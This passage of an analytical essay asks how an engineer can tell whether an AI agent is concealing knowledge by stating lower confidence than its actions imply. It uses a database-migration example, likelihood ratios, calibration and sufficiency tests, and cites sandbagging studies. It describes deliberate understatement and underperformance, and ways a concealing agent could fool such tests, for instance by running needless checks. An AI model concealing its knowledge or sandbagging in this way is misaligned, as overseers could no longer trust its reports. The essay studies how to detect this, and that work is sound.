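The engineer's conclusion would not follow even if one of the rules were correct. The rules concern which premises an agent *should* use, while her argument depends on which premises an agent *can* use. Under Hawthorne and Stanley's rule, an agent that is only 60 percent sure the database runs version 14 reasons badly if it uses "the database runs version 14" as a premise, but it can do so without hiding a belief. The agent could also follow the rule and reach the same plan from the premise "version 14 is the most likely",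 which it may well know.

### Believing without being certain

Even if the agent did believe that the database ran version 14, it could still have been uncertain, according to Ross and Schroeder's account of belief. They argue that believing a claim involves an automatic disposition to treat it as true in reasoning, which other considerations can override. Someone can have this disposition while giving the claim a credence below 1.

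Ross and Schroeder's reason is that nobody can consider every possibility. Renzo can't rule out that the fare has gone up, that the train is running late or that someone will mug him on the way, but if he weighed every such possibility, the shop would close before he decided. The decision theorist Leonard Savage acknowledged that any workable calculation has to treat uncertain outcomes as if they were certain. People can't always work out first which possibilities to ignore, because that reasoning would need simplifying too. Ross and Schroeder conclude that some of the simplifying must be automatic.

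The disposition is overridden when a mistake would obviously have serious consequences. In another of their examples, Hannah has told Sarah that the sandwich on the left is peanut butter and the one on the right is almond butter. Sarah can't tell them apart by looking. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah offers her the one on the right without hesitation. When her nephew, who has a severe peanut allergy, asks for a sandwich, she gives him tuna, although her evidence about the other two sandwiches hasn't changed.

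An observer also cannot simply infer a person's credence in a claim from their disposition to treat it as true. Ross and Schroeder imagine a man, Quirin, who treats a claim as true when his credence in it is between 99 and 99.9999 percent. When his credence is higher but short of certainty, he treats the claim only as extremely probable. Quirin is odd but possible, and he relies unreservedly on claims he is slightly less sure of than those he treats only as extremely probable.

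So it is coherent to say "I believe it, but I could be wrong". There is less support for saying "I believe it, and I am 60 percent sure". The claims people treat as true in these examples are close to certain, and Renzo doesn't ignore the even chance that the cheaper train won't stop. If an agent really is 60 percent sure and plans for version 14, it is better described as accepting version 14 than as believing it. The engineer's third step is therefore weakest when the agent hedged mildly and strongest when it said "I have no idea", which is hard to reconcile with a settled disposition to reason as if the version were 14.

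### Sincere reports that do not fit behaviour

The agent's report may be sincere even if its behaviour shows more confidence than the report does. Schwitzgebel's *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* describes people who mean what they say but often act as if they thought the opposite. Juliet, a philosophy professor, has studied the evidence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, yet she is more surprised by a good comment from a black student than from a white one. The Stoics have convinced Kaipeng that death is not bad, but he trembles on the battlefield. Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but drives towards it the next two mornings.

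Philosophers disagree about what such people believe. Some say that Juliet believes what she sincerely judges and that her reactions come from something other than belief. Others say that her behaviour shows her real belief, that she shifts between two beliefs, or that she holds both at once. Schwitzgebel argues that it is not quite right to say either that she believes in equality or that she doesn't. He thinks a careful observer should instead describe in detail how she tends to speak, feel and act. He adds that these tendencies vary in so many ways that a single number for a person's confidence is often inadequate.

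Juliet isn't a liar on any of these views, partly because Schwitzgebel stipulates that she is sincere. The engineer has no guarantee that her agent is sincere. Schwitzgebel's cases show that a mismatch doesn't imply insincerity, but they don't show how often actual mismatches are innocent.

Ben's case also shows that behaviour isn't always a better guide than words to what someone knows. He has the right information but drives the wrong way out of habit. Similarly, an agent that had seen mostly version 14 migration scripts in training might write version 14 commands out of habit, even though its "60 percent" summarised its evidence more accurately than its commands did.

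Clarke's *Assertion, Belief, and Context* offers another way to reconcile a sincere report with later reliance. Clarke argues that whether someone believes a claim depends on which alternatives they are considering, so the same state can be a belief in one context and not in another. When the engineer asks about the version, the agent considers all four possibilities and can't sincerely assert that it is 14. When the agent later works out the order of the commands, it may no longer be considering the other versions, and the same state may then count as a belief that the version is 14.

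### How much one use of a claim shows

The engineer's argument fails as a proof, but the plan might still be evidence that the agent knew more than it said. The usual measure of such evidence is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. An observer multiplies their prior odds on the first hypothesis by this ratio to get their odds after the observation.

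Suppose the engineer compares two hypotheses. In the first, the agent is honest and well calibrated, with a credence of 60 percent. In the second, it is concealing a credence of 95 percent and is right 95 percent of the time. Either agent would almost certainly write the plan for version 14, so the likelihood ratio is 1. If the engineer thought beforehand that there was a 5 percent chance of concealment, she should still think so after reading the plan.

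She learns slightly more when the plan turns out to be for the right version. This happens 95 percent of the time with a concealing agent and 60 percent of the time with an honest one, so the ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, and her 5 percent should rise to about 8 percent. A wrong version is stronger evidence against concealment than a right one is for it, because the ratio is then 5/40, or one eighth, and her 5 percent should fall to less than 1 percent.

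The ratio for a correct use is at most 1 divided by the stated confidence, a limit reached only if a concealing agent would always be right. For a stated confidence of 60 percent, the limit is 1/0.6, or about 1.7. It is about 1.1 for 90 percent and 10 for 10 percent. Small ratios can combine into strong evidence over many items.

A ratio of 1.6 also provides no evidence of motive. An agent that honestly underrates its own knowledge would be right 95 percent of the time too, so a correct plan is equally likely under honest underconfidence and concealment, which makes the ratio between them 1.

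### When one use is strong evidence

A single use of a fact can be strong evidence that an agent concealed its knowledge if an honest agent would almost never have acted the same way. Suppose an agent that needs a four-digit code to open an archive says it has no idea what the code is, then enters the right one on its first attempt. If all 10,000 codes are equally likely, an agent with no idea has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing this, while an agent that knows the code is almost certain to. The ratio of these probabilities is about 10,000 to 1 in favor of the agent having known the code. An engineer who had put the chance that the agent knew the code at 1 in 1,000 should now be about 91 percent sure that it did.

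That figure depends on the code being hard to guess. If 5 percent of people chose 1234, an honest agent that tried that code first would succeed 5 percent of the time, and the ratio would be only 20. If the agent had 100 attempts at a random code, the ratio would be 100. The agent might also have found the code in a file after it made its report. And some people can type a code they can't recite. So even a ratio of 10,000 shows only that the agent had the information, and the engineer needs other evidence that the agent hid it.

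Skipping a check that an agent's stated credence would justify can also be evidence of concealment. The 10-minute check is worth skipping only above a credence of about 83 percent, so an honest agent at 60 percent should check and an agent at 95 percent should not. If an honest agent would skip the check by mistake 2 percent of the time and a concealing agent would skip it 90 percent of the time, skipping is 45 times as likely from the concealing agent.

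The engineer has to know how long the agent expected the check to take and how much harm it expected from a mistake. If it expected the check to take 30 minutes, 60 percent confidence was enough to justify skipping it. She also has to know how competent the agent is, because language models often check too much or too little. If honest agents skipped this check 30 percent of the time, the ratio would fall from 45 to 3. A concealing agent could lower it further by running checks it didn't need, and halving its rate of skipping would halve the ratio.

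The agent may also lack an exact credence. Lennertz (2022), in *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, discusses people whose evidence supports only a range, such as a 10 to 80 percent chance of rain. He considers two bets, one that pays $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, and another that pays $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Together they guarantee a $5 profit, yet someone who assumed an 80 percent chance of rain for the first bet and a 10 percent chance for the second would refuse both.

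The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people in this position must act on some exact value within the range, and that it can be rational to use different values at different times. Lennertz proposes that using such a value means accepting it, in Bratman's and Cohen's sense. An agent with a credence somewhere between 50 and 90 percent could then report 60 percent and later skip the check because it is acting on 85 percent, without deceiving anyone. Moss thinks that people can't usually switch values quickly or without effort, so this excuse is weaker for a person whose report and decision are only moments apart. The excuse may be stronger for a language model, since Smolin and Wilder found that a model's stated probability could vary considerably with the reasoning it happened to produce first.

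### Assumptions that models leave unstated

A plan can look more certain than the report before it simply because the agent didn't repeat its doubts. Even an honest agent may not open with "assuming the database runs version 14", as the engineer might expect. In *Wrong with Confidence*, five models received 142 factual questions in two forms, one complete and one with the main subject removed. For example, a question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models stated this kind of assumption in only 27 of their 471 answers to the incomplete questions.

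The models asked for the missing information or declined to answer in 33.7 percent of cases with incomplete questions. They answered the rest, and 52.0 percent of these answers were wrong, compared with 39.1 percent for the complete questions. Their wording gave little sign of this higher error rate. They hedged 27.3 percent of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3 percent of those to complete ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

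If honest agents leave their assumptions unstated as often as these models did, about 94 percent of the time, then an unstated assumption favours concealment by a likelihood ratio of at most 1.06. The real rate for a migration agent could be quite different. The experiment's instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged caveats, and the text search used to count stated assumptions may have missed some. An agent that has just reported its uncertainty might be more likely to mention it again, or less likely because it already has.

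### Uncertainty lost between steps

Agents often work in several steps, each building on earlier results. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls passing a result from one step to the next a handoff. If a handoff leaves out the result's uncertainty, agents may treat a tentative judgement as a reliable premise in later steps.

Suppose one step of the migration inspects the old server, concludes that version 14 is 60 percent likely and reports this to the engineer. It then writes "version: 14" in a notes file. The step that writes the plan reads this file, which doesn't mention the uncertainty. If the engineer asked that step how sure it was, it might sincerely answer 95 percent. The agent as a whole has become more confident without learning anything, even though no step has concealed what it believed.

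Writing "version: 14 (60 percent)" would help, but Shi and colleagues point out that a bare score leaves out the alternatives. If a command then fails, the planning step has a record that version 14 was doubtful but not that version 15 was the next most likely. Describing the alternatives and the evidence in full would preserve this information, but processing that description at every later step would take time and money.

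Their own method passes on a compact numerical record of each candidate answer and how well supported it is, then updates the record as new evidence arrives. In their tests, one step received private evidence about a question, and a later step answered it using the handoff and new public evidence. With the model Qwen3-8B on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the method scored 0.725 out of 1, against 0.675 for the best of four rival methods. The later step was better at correcting errors when the handoff included information about the candidates' content, not just their probabilities. These experiments test a remedy and do not measure how often ordinary agents lose uncertainty between steps.

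If the engineer has the agent's notes, she can see whether the caveat was lost this way. A file containing only "version: 14" would explain why the plan shows no doubt. If the 60 percent estimate is repeated in the notes all the way to the planning step and the agent still skips the 10-minute check, a lost caveat is no longer a good explanation.

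## Comparing accuracy with stated confidence over many items

One correct plan raises the engineer's suspicion of concealment only from 5 to 8 percent. If the agent migrates 200 databases, she can compare how often it was right with the confidence it stated. That is a much stronger test, although it can still misclassify both honest and concealing agents.

### The basic test

The engineer can run the test in five steps:

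1. She lists the databases before she sees any of the agent's work on them.
2. For each database, she asks the agent which version is running and how probable that is, and records both answers.
3. The agent writes its plan, and she notes which version it relied on.
4. She finds out which version was really running and marks the agent's version right or wrong.
5. She adds up the stated probabilities and compares the sum with the number of right versions.

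She needs to choose the list in advance because otherwise she would tend to pick the striking cases. If she reviewed only the migrations that went well, nearly every version would be right, whatever the agent had said about it.

The engineer also has to enter the probability that the agent assigned to the value it relied on. An agent that is 60 percent sure of version 14 may still plan for version 13, which it thinks is 15 percent likely, to avoid corrupting the data. The engineer should enter 15 percent here, because entering 60 would make a cautious agent look overconfident.

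Suppose the agent says 60 percent for all 200 databases and relies on its best guess each time. If it is honest and well calibrated, it should be right about 200 × 0.6 = 120 of them. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from 120 by chance, is

√(200 × 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 6.9.

A count of 124 is 0.6 standard deviations above 120, which is unremarkable. A count of 170 is 7.2 standard deviations above 120, and an agent that was right 60 percent of the time would almost never reach it.

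The stated probabilities don't have to be equal. If the agent says 60 percent for 100 databases, 80 percent for 50 and 90 percent for the other 50, the engineer should expect 60 + 40 + 45 = 145 correct versions. To get the standard deviation, she adds up p × (1 − p) over all the databases and takes the square root, which gives about 6.0.

Language models are usually overconfident on such tests. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) had three models attempt 100 programming tasks and then estimate the chance that each finished solution was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates averaged 73 percent, but it succeeded on 35 percent of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77 percent and achieved 22, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61 percent and achieved 27. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for a prediction before they started, and all of them were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage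 points. These estimates concern whole tasks rather than single facts, but they suggest that an agent that is right far more often than its stated confidence implies would be unusual.

Habitual overconfidence could also hide concealment. If an agent's stated confidence is normally 20 points above its accuracy but matches it on one subject, the agent may have lowered its stated confidence on that subject, and the test would not detect this.

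### How many items the engineer needs

The engineer can also combine the likelihood ratios from separate databases, which multiply if the databases are independent. When she compares 95 percent accuracy with 60, twenty right versions out of 20 give

(0.95/0.6)²⁰ ≈ 9,800,

which would raise a suspicion of 5 percent to 99.8 percent if these were the only two possibilities.

The result can depend heavily on which hypotheses the engineer compares. Each wrong version divides the ratio by eight, so 16 right versions out of 20 give a ratio of only about 0.4. This favours 60 percent accuracy over 95 percent, even though 16 is well above the 12 expected at 60 percent accuracy. The agent may be right about 80 percent of the time, which neither hypothesis allows for.

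Smaller gaps take more items to detect. Suppose the engineer wants a test that wrongly flags a calibrated agent at most 5 percent of the time and catches a miscalibrated one 80 percent of the time. If the agent says 60 percent and is really right 95 percent of the time, ten databases are enough. For a true accuracy of 75 percent, the usual approximation gives

n = [(1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.84 × √(0.75 × 0.25)) / 0.15]² ≈ 61

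independent databases. For a true accuracy of 65 percent, she would need nearly 600.

A miscalibrated agent can easily pass a test with too few items. Dienes (2015), in *How Bayesian statistics are needed to determine whether mental states are unconscious*, points out that an ordinary significance test cannot distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence either way, whereas a likelihood ratio can. An agent that says it is 60 percent confident might be right on 14 of 20 databases, or on 124 of 200. Neither count is significantly above 60 percent. The first is about 1.4 times as likely if the agent's true accuracy is 75 percent as if it is 60, so it hardly helps the engineer to decide. The second is about 3,100 times as likely if the true accuracy is 60 percent as if it is 75.

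### Why matching averages do not clear an agent

Even that second result would not show that the agent had told the engineer what it knew. Suppose its answers are correct for 95 percent of the first 100 databases and 25 percent of the second 100, where it is only guessing among four versions. It states 60 percent confidence every time. On average, 120 of its 200 answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated.

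The engineer loses time because of what the agent left out. A report of 60 percent is below the 83 percent threshold for skipping the 10-minute check, so she has every database checked, which takes 2,000 minutes. If the agent had reported 95 and 25 percent, she would have skipped the first 100 checks. About five of those plans would have been wrong, losing her 60 minutes each, or 300 minutes in total. The remaining checks would have taken 1,000 minutes, so she would have saved 700 minutes.

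Statisticians distinguish a forecast's *reliability*, or calibration, from its *resolution*, the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, trace the distinction to DeGroot and Fienberg (1983) and explain how the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts, combines the two. The score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Saying 60 percent every time gives the agent a score of 0.24. Saying 95 and 25 percent would have given it about 0.12, and all of the improvement comes from resolution.

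The score alone doesn't show that the agent held anything back, because an agent that really had a 60 percent chance of being right on every database would also score 0.24. To tell these agents apart, the engineer has to divide the databases into groups.

One way to compare accuracy with confidence is to group the items by subject. *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a model that is underconfident about the capitals of US states and overconfident about academic citations. Its scores can be perfectly calibrated when both kinds of question are pooled, so the paper proposes requiring calibration within each group as well. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) found that, in practice, answers with the same confidence score differed greatly in accuracy between groups, including groups based on popularity.

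Differences in accuracy between subjects show that the reports lack information, but not that the agent had it, because the agent may not realise that it is better at capitals than at citations. Grouping the items by the agent's own actions reveals more. If the agent skips the 10-minute check for the first 100 databases and makes it for the second 100, it has acted on a difference that it never reported. The engineer can then compare the accuracy of the versions the agent named before any checking. Of these, 95 percent were right where it skipped the check and 25 percent where it checked. If the true rate were 60 percent in both groups, a 70-point gap would be ten standard deviations from the expected gap of zero.

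A *sufficient report* is a stated confidence after which the agent's actions tell an observer nothing more about the truth. In symbols,

P(right | report, action) = P(right | report).

Always reporting 60 percent fails this condition, because an engineer who knows the reported figure still learns a lot from seeing whether the agent checks. Yamin and colleagues turned the condition into a formal test for language models. They write that a rational agent that fails it must "know more than they say".

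A report can be calibrated without being sufficient, or sufficient without being calibrated. The table shows four ways the same agent might report its confidence:

| Stated for the first 100 | Stated for the second 100 | Calibrated? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | Yes | Yes |
| 60% | 60% | Yes | No |
| 70% | 20% | No | Yes |
| 40% | 40% | No | No |

The agent in the third row is underconfident, but an engineer with a record of its past work can correct for that by reading "70" as 95 and "20" as 25. She can't correct the second agent's reports this way, since any rule that replaces 60 with another number gives all 200 databases the same new number. The basic test also detects a problem in the third agent's reports, which add up to 90 when it is right about 120 databases, but it detects none in the second agent's.

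An agent could pass both tests and still hide what it knows. If it reported 60 percent confidence every time and checked all 200 databases, its actions would not reveal what it knew, though the unnecessary checks would waste 700 minutes.

Actions can also predict the truth when the agent has nothing to hide. Suppose it skips the check on small databases because mistakes there are easy to fix. If its guesses also happen to be more accurate for small databases, and it hasn't noticed, it will be right more often when it skips the check. The engineer can guard against this by comparing databases of similar size.

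### Honest agents with noisy reports

An honest agent may report its credence with some random error. Suppose its credence is 60 percent for each of its claims about 100 databases and 90 percent for each of its claims about another 100, and both figures are well calibrated. In a random fifth of its reports, it says 90 percent when its credence is 60 percent, or 60 percent when its credence is 90 percent.

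The databases that it reports at 60 percent are then a mixture. Four fifths of them really have a 60 percent chance of being right and one fifth have a 90 percent chance, so overall

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%

are right. The agent looks underconfident. Its actions also predict the truth, because it acts on its credence and not on the misreported number. Of the 100 databases reported at 60 percent, it checks 80 and is right about 48 of them. It skips the check on the other 20, where its credence is 90 percent, and is right about 18. An engineer who saw only these 100 databases might conclude that the agent had concealed its knowledge of 20 of them.

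The error shows in the databases reported at 90 percent. The agent is right about only 84 percent of these, so it looks overconfident there, and over all 200 databases the two errors cancel. If a concealing agent instead lowered a fifth of its 90 percent reports to 60 and never raised any, it would be right about 65 percent of the items reported at 60, much as before, but still right about 90 percent of those reported at 90. The engineer would need several hundred databases to distinguish 84 from 90 percent reliably, and an agent could also lower some reports and raise none out of habitual caution.

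Language models' reports contain this kind of noise. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked models from two families for their confidence in fixed answers to 100 trivia questions, using prompts that differed in wording but not in meaning. Stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For an agent that acts only when its stated confidence is at least 80 percent, the new wording would have changed 4 to 9 percent of decisions. The reports were still informative, since the models gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 95 percent of the time.

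Other measurements vary widely. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), repeated ratings of the same question had an average standard deviation of about 2 percentage points for one combination of model and test, and nearly 13 for another. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence reports in two formats, one of them a whole number from 0 to 100. The correlation between them was only 0.126, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The paper had set 0.6 as the minimum for treating confidence as a stable property of the model.

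Part of the mismatch may also arise because stated confidence measures something other than the chance of being right. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that stated confidence was a substantially better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer than of whether the answer was correct. Doubt expressed in words is also a poor guide to a model's own confidence. Yona and colleagues put the best current models at 0.5 to 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 means that wording and confidence are unrelated. A mismatch between words and knowledge is therefore common in models that have no apparent reason to conceal anything.

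### Picking out the unsure items afterwards

The engineer makes the problem worse if she goes back through the records and checks the agent's accuracy only on the databases it sounded least sure about, because those are the cases where its stated confidence is most likely to have come out too low by chance.

Psychologists studying unconscious knowledge have long made the same mistake. They measure how well people perform a task and whether those people report any awareness of what they have learned, then select the people or trials with the lowest awareness. If performance is still better than chance in that group, they conclude that the knowledge is unconscious. Shanks (2016) argues in *Regressive research* that *regression to the mean* can produce this result by itself. People who score extremely low on one measure will usually score closer to average on another, because their low score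 was partly due to bad luck that is unlikely to recur.

Shanks simulated 200 people, each with a single level of knowledge that determined both a performance score and an awareness score, so nobody had purely unconscious knowledge. He added a separate random error to each score, then selected the people whose awareness score was zero or less. Their average performance score was 64, compared with 101 for the whole group and 0 for someone who knew nothing. Most of the selected people had some awareness, but a negative error had lowered their awareness score to zero or less, which made them seem to know a good deal without being aware of it.

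The size of the effect depends on the correlation r between the two measures. A group that averages z standard deviations below the mean on one measure should average only r × z standard deviations below the mean on the other. In the simulation, r was 0.28, and the quarter of people with the lowest awareness averaged 1.3 standard deviations below the mean in awareness. They should therefore have averaged only about 0.36 standard deviations below the mean in performance.

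Shanks also showed the effect in real data. Forty people searched for a letter T among Ls on a screen. Some layouts recurred with the T in the same place, and people found it faster in those. Afterwards they saw the repeated layouts without the T and had to pick the quarter of the screen where it belonged. On one half of this test, 14 people did no better than the 25 percent expected from guessing, although repetition had sped up their searches by 116 milliseconds on average. On the other half, nine of the 14 improved and two got worse, and their average rose by 8 percentage points. Many of them evidently had some awareness that the first score did not detect.

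This effect is stronger when the measure is less reliable. The two halves of Shanks's awareness test correlated at 0.37. *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* reports a reliability of only 0.15 for the awareness measure in another published study.

Shanks's remedy is to use two independent measures, one to select the cases and the other to estimate awareness in them. The engineer could ask for the agent's confidence in two fresh sessions, pick out the databases with low first reports, and compare the agent's accuracy on those databases with the second reports. Two reports are needed even with the model's temperature set to 0. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) notes that rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change the model's answers.

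The remedy is exact only if the errors average out to zero. Errors from swapped reports don't, because a swap always raises a 60 and lowers a 90. For databases first reported at 60 percent, the second reports would average 69.6 percent, while the agent would be right 66 percent of the time. The agent would look 6 points underconfident on the first reports and almost 4 points overconfident on the second.

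Researchers disagree about whether selecting cases afterwards can be made valid. *Progressing, not regressing* accepts Shanks's argument and proposes a statistical correction. Schmidt, Wolkersdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts*, want researchers to abandon the practice, and they criticise a best-practices paper by 32 authors for condoning it. They object that corrections often need strong assumptions, and they think random error is the smaller problem. Someone who says they saw nothing may require a lot of evidence before saying "I saw it", and may still be able to tell the stimuli apart quite well.

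The same applies to an agent that answers in words. Of two agents with a credence of 75 percent, one may say it is "unsure" and the other "fairly sure" because they set different standards for being sure. If the engineer selects every "unsure" answer and treats it as a credence near 50 percent, she will conclude that only the first agent has hidden knowledge.

The engineer can avoid this problem by setting conditions in which the agent should be unsure, instead of selecting the cases in which it says it is unsure. Shanks mentions an early psychologist, Boris Sidis, who placed people so far from a printed card that they saw only a blur. He could then analyse all their guesses without picking out the trials on which they felt unsure. Similarly, the engineer could draw up a set of databases about which the agent should have almost no information and score its guesses on all of them.

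### What happens between the report and the use

An honest agent can learn the right version after it makes its report. Suppose it reports 60 percent confidence for each of the 200 databases, then checks half of them without error and relies on what it finds. It will then rely on the right version for all 100 checked databases and about 60 of the others. The total, about 160, is 5.8 standard deviations above the expected 120, even though the agent concealed nothing.

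Further reasoning can have a similar effect, and confidence can also fall as work goes on. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents' stated confidence during long tasks averaged 77 percent halfway through and 65 percent at the end, when they had seen more of the results of their work. Confidence reported in the middle of a task may therefore no longer match the agent's confidence when it acts.

The engineer can deal with this by scoring the version the agent named in its report. If the agent's 60 percent confidence is well calibrated, later checks will confirm that version about 60 percent of the time, however much the agent learns. She also has to count the databases for which the agent dropped its first guess, because if she scored only the cases in which it kept that guess after a perfect check, every guess would be right.

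Alternatively, she could ask for a new report just before the agent acts. This report would reflect what the agent had learned, so a large gap would be harder to explain. But the question might make the agent reconsider, so she should record whether the agent changed its answer.

Retries can inflate the count too. An agent that plans for version 14, sees the migration fail and tries version 15 will probably find the right version eventually, but only its first attempt is evidence of its original credence.

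The engineer also has to score whether the agent was right about the version, not whether the migration succeeded. Suppose the agent is right about the version 60 percent of the time, and half of the plans written for the wrong version work anyway because the commands are the same. Then 80 percent of the migrations succeed, and counting successes would again give her 160 out of 200 from an honest agent. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) asks agents to predict the final outcome because long tasks often have many valid solutions, which makes it unclear whether any single step was correct. The final outcome is a sensible target for predicting success, but it doesn't measure how well an agent knows a particular fact.

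All of these calculations assume that the items are independent. If the 200 databases belong to ten companies, and each company runs the same version on all 20 of its servers, the agent may in effect be answering only ten questions. Being right about eight companies would then give 160 right answers. An agent that is right 60 percent of the time would be right about at least eight of the ten companies roughly one time in six, but would almost never be right about 160 or more of 200 independent databases. If the 20 databases in the earlier calculation all shared a version, 20 right answers would give a likelihood ratio of 1.6, not 9,800.

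Weaker links between items also matter. If answers for servers in the same company have a correlation of 0.1, the 200 databases provide about as much information as 69 independent ones. The standard deviation of the count rises from 6.9 to 11.8, so a count of 170 is 4.2 standard deviations above the expected count instead of 7.2.

Dependence causes a different problem when a plan needs several facts at once. Suppose the agent states 60 percent confidence in both the version and the operating system, and the engineer multiplies the two figures to get a 36 percent chance that both are right. If the agent took both facts from the same document, which is either current or out of date, both may be right 60 percent of the time. The agent would then seem to know more than it said, but only because the engineer wrongly treated the facts as independent. Lin and colleagues prove the general point with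 two steps that depend on the same coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives 25 percent, but the chance that both succeed is 50 percent if both need heads and zero if they need opposite sides.

### From a mismatch to concealment

Suppose a gap remains after the engineer has dealt with all of this, and the agent reports 60 percent confidence but is right 95 percent of the time. A habit of hedging would produce the same figures as concealment. To test for concealment, she has to change the consequences of the report and keep everything else the same.

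Researchers face a similar problem with *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure as strategic and context-dependent. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) calls for ways to tell it from incompetence by behaviour alone, since testers may be unable to see a model's internals. One approach, used in *Propensities Please* (2026), is to ask the same questions with and without a note that high scores will count against the model.

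The engineer could test the agent's stated confidence the same way. In randomly chosen sessions, she tells the agent that the security team will investigate how it came to know any version it reports with more than 90 percent confidence. In the others, she tells it that an archive will store those reports. Suppose the agent is right 95 percent of the time in both kinds of session. If it states 60 percent confidence in both, the threat of an investigation doesn't explain why its stated confidence is so low. If it states 90 percent in the archive sessions and 60 percent in the security team sessions, something about the security team has lowered its stated confidence by 30 points.

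Such a change is easier to detect than a gap in accuracy because the engineer can compare reports directly, without waiting for right and wrong answers to accumulate. If the reports have a standard deviation of 20 points, the engineer could use 100 independent reports in each condition to estimate the difference with a standard error of about 3 points, so a drop of 10 points would be clearly detectable.

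Context can also change a language model's confidence for reasons unrelated to motive. In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a model shown the same partial reasoning reported lower confidence on average without additional context than with it. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), cues about attitude in the prompt consistently raised the models' stated confidence and weakened its connection with their internal probabilities. Mentioning a security team might likewise make an agent sound more careful, as it would many people.

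The engineer therefore needs to vary the wording and the consequences separately. She could also reverse the incentive, for example by telling the agent that a report *below* 70 percent will trigger the investigation. An agent that chooses its reports to avoid an investigation should now report more than 70 percent, while an agent that becomes cautious whenever someone mentions security should still report low numbers.

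Numbers are more useful than words in this comparison. If the engineer says that a false "I'm sure" would be very harmful, an honest agent might reasonably require stronger evidence before saying "sure". *The Challenge of Inferring Unconscious Mental Processes* makes the same point about people, whose reports of what they saw can change with instructions or payoffs while the experience itself stays the same. When the agent is asked for a probability instead, its answer is less likely to reflect a change in its standard for saying "sure".

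The topics on which an agent reports low confidence can also be a clue. An agent that understates its confidence only about what it learned from files it had no permission to open has a more obvious reason to conceal than one that hedges about everything. But honest underconfidence also varies by topic, as the example of state capitals shows, and training might have taught a model to hedge about anything to do with security. The engineer could separate these explanations by randomly assigning facts of the same kind to open or restricted files, all of which the agent is able to read. If the agent is equally accurate about both sets of facts but reports lower confidence in those from restricted files, the subject matter can't explain the difference. A general habit of caution about restricted files still could, so she should also vary who will read the report.

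Retraining offers another test, because if the agent is bad at putting its confidence into words, training it to do so should narrow the gap. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* fine-tunes models for this purpose, and measures a model's confidence in an answer by how rarely its other answers to the same question contradict it. After such training, an honest agent's reports should improve on both open and restricted files.

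If a gap remains after the training, the training may simply have failed. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) tried to teach a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to state a confidence that reflected how consistent its answers were. The preregistered experiment gave a negative result, and the paper got a positive one only with a change made afterwards. The engineer should first confirm that the training has worked on facts the agent has no reason to hide.

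A gap that closes after training doesn't show that the agent had been honest either. Training that rewards accurate reports could teach a concealing agent to stop concealing, or to report accurately only when it expects a check. Training on consistency has a further weakness, because an agent that deliberately varied its answers would seem unsure and would learn to report that it was unsure. Scoring its reports against the true versions would avoid this, provided the agent still relied on the right versions. If, after training, the gap remains only for restricted files and only when the security team will read the report, a general habit of hedging no longer explains it.

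## Experiments comparing what language models say with what they choose

The engineer's comparison works best if an honest agent's choices normally fit the probabilities it reports. Language models' choices often don't, even when the models have nothing to hide. *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive Dissonance?* (Mondal, Dolamic and colleagues, 2024) reports a simple case in models from early 2024. When asked about a fair die, the models could correctly say that each face has a probability of one sixth. But when given a text that described the roll and broke off just before the result, they assigned far too much probability to 1 as the next word. Nobody can know how a fair die will land, so the mismatch can't come from hidden knowledge.

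Completing a sentence is hardly a decision. In later studies, models placed bets, looked up answers, declined to answer and diagnosed patients.

### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The betting test used 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all opened after the models' training data ended. They measured each model's probability for an event both by asking for a number and by reading off the probabilities of "T" and "F" as the next token. In a separate prompt, they then showed the model a market price and gave it an imaginary $100 to bet.

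A bettor should back whichever side the market underprices. If a model gives an event a probability p of 55.4 percent and the market price m implies 45.4 percent, the model should bet on Yes. To maximise its expected winnings, it should stake the whole $100. Pal and colleagues also asked the models to maximise the expected logarithm of their money, a goal that makes large losses count for more. The best stake is then a fraction of the money,

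(p − m)/(1 − m) = 0.1/0.546 ≈ 18.3%,

or about $18.

All the models except Gemma 2 9B consistently picked the right side when betting on a fair coin in a mispriced market, so most of them understood the task. On the real questions, each model bet on the side favoured by its own probability at most 79 percent of the time, and the GPT models bet on the other side more than half the time. When the goal was logarithmic, most models' bets were further from the best bet, on average, than a bet of zero would have been.

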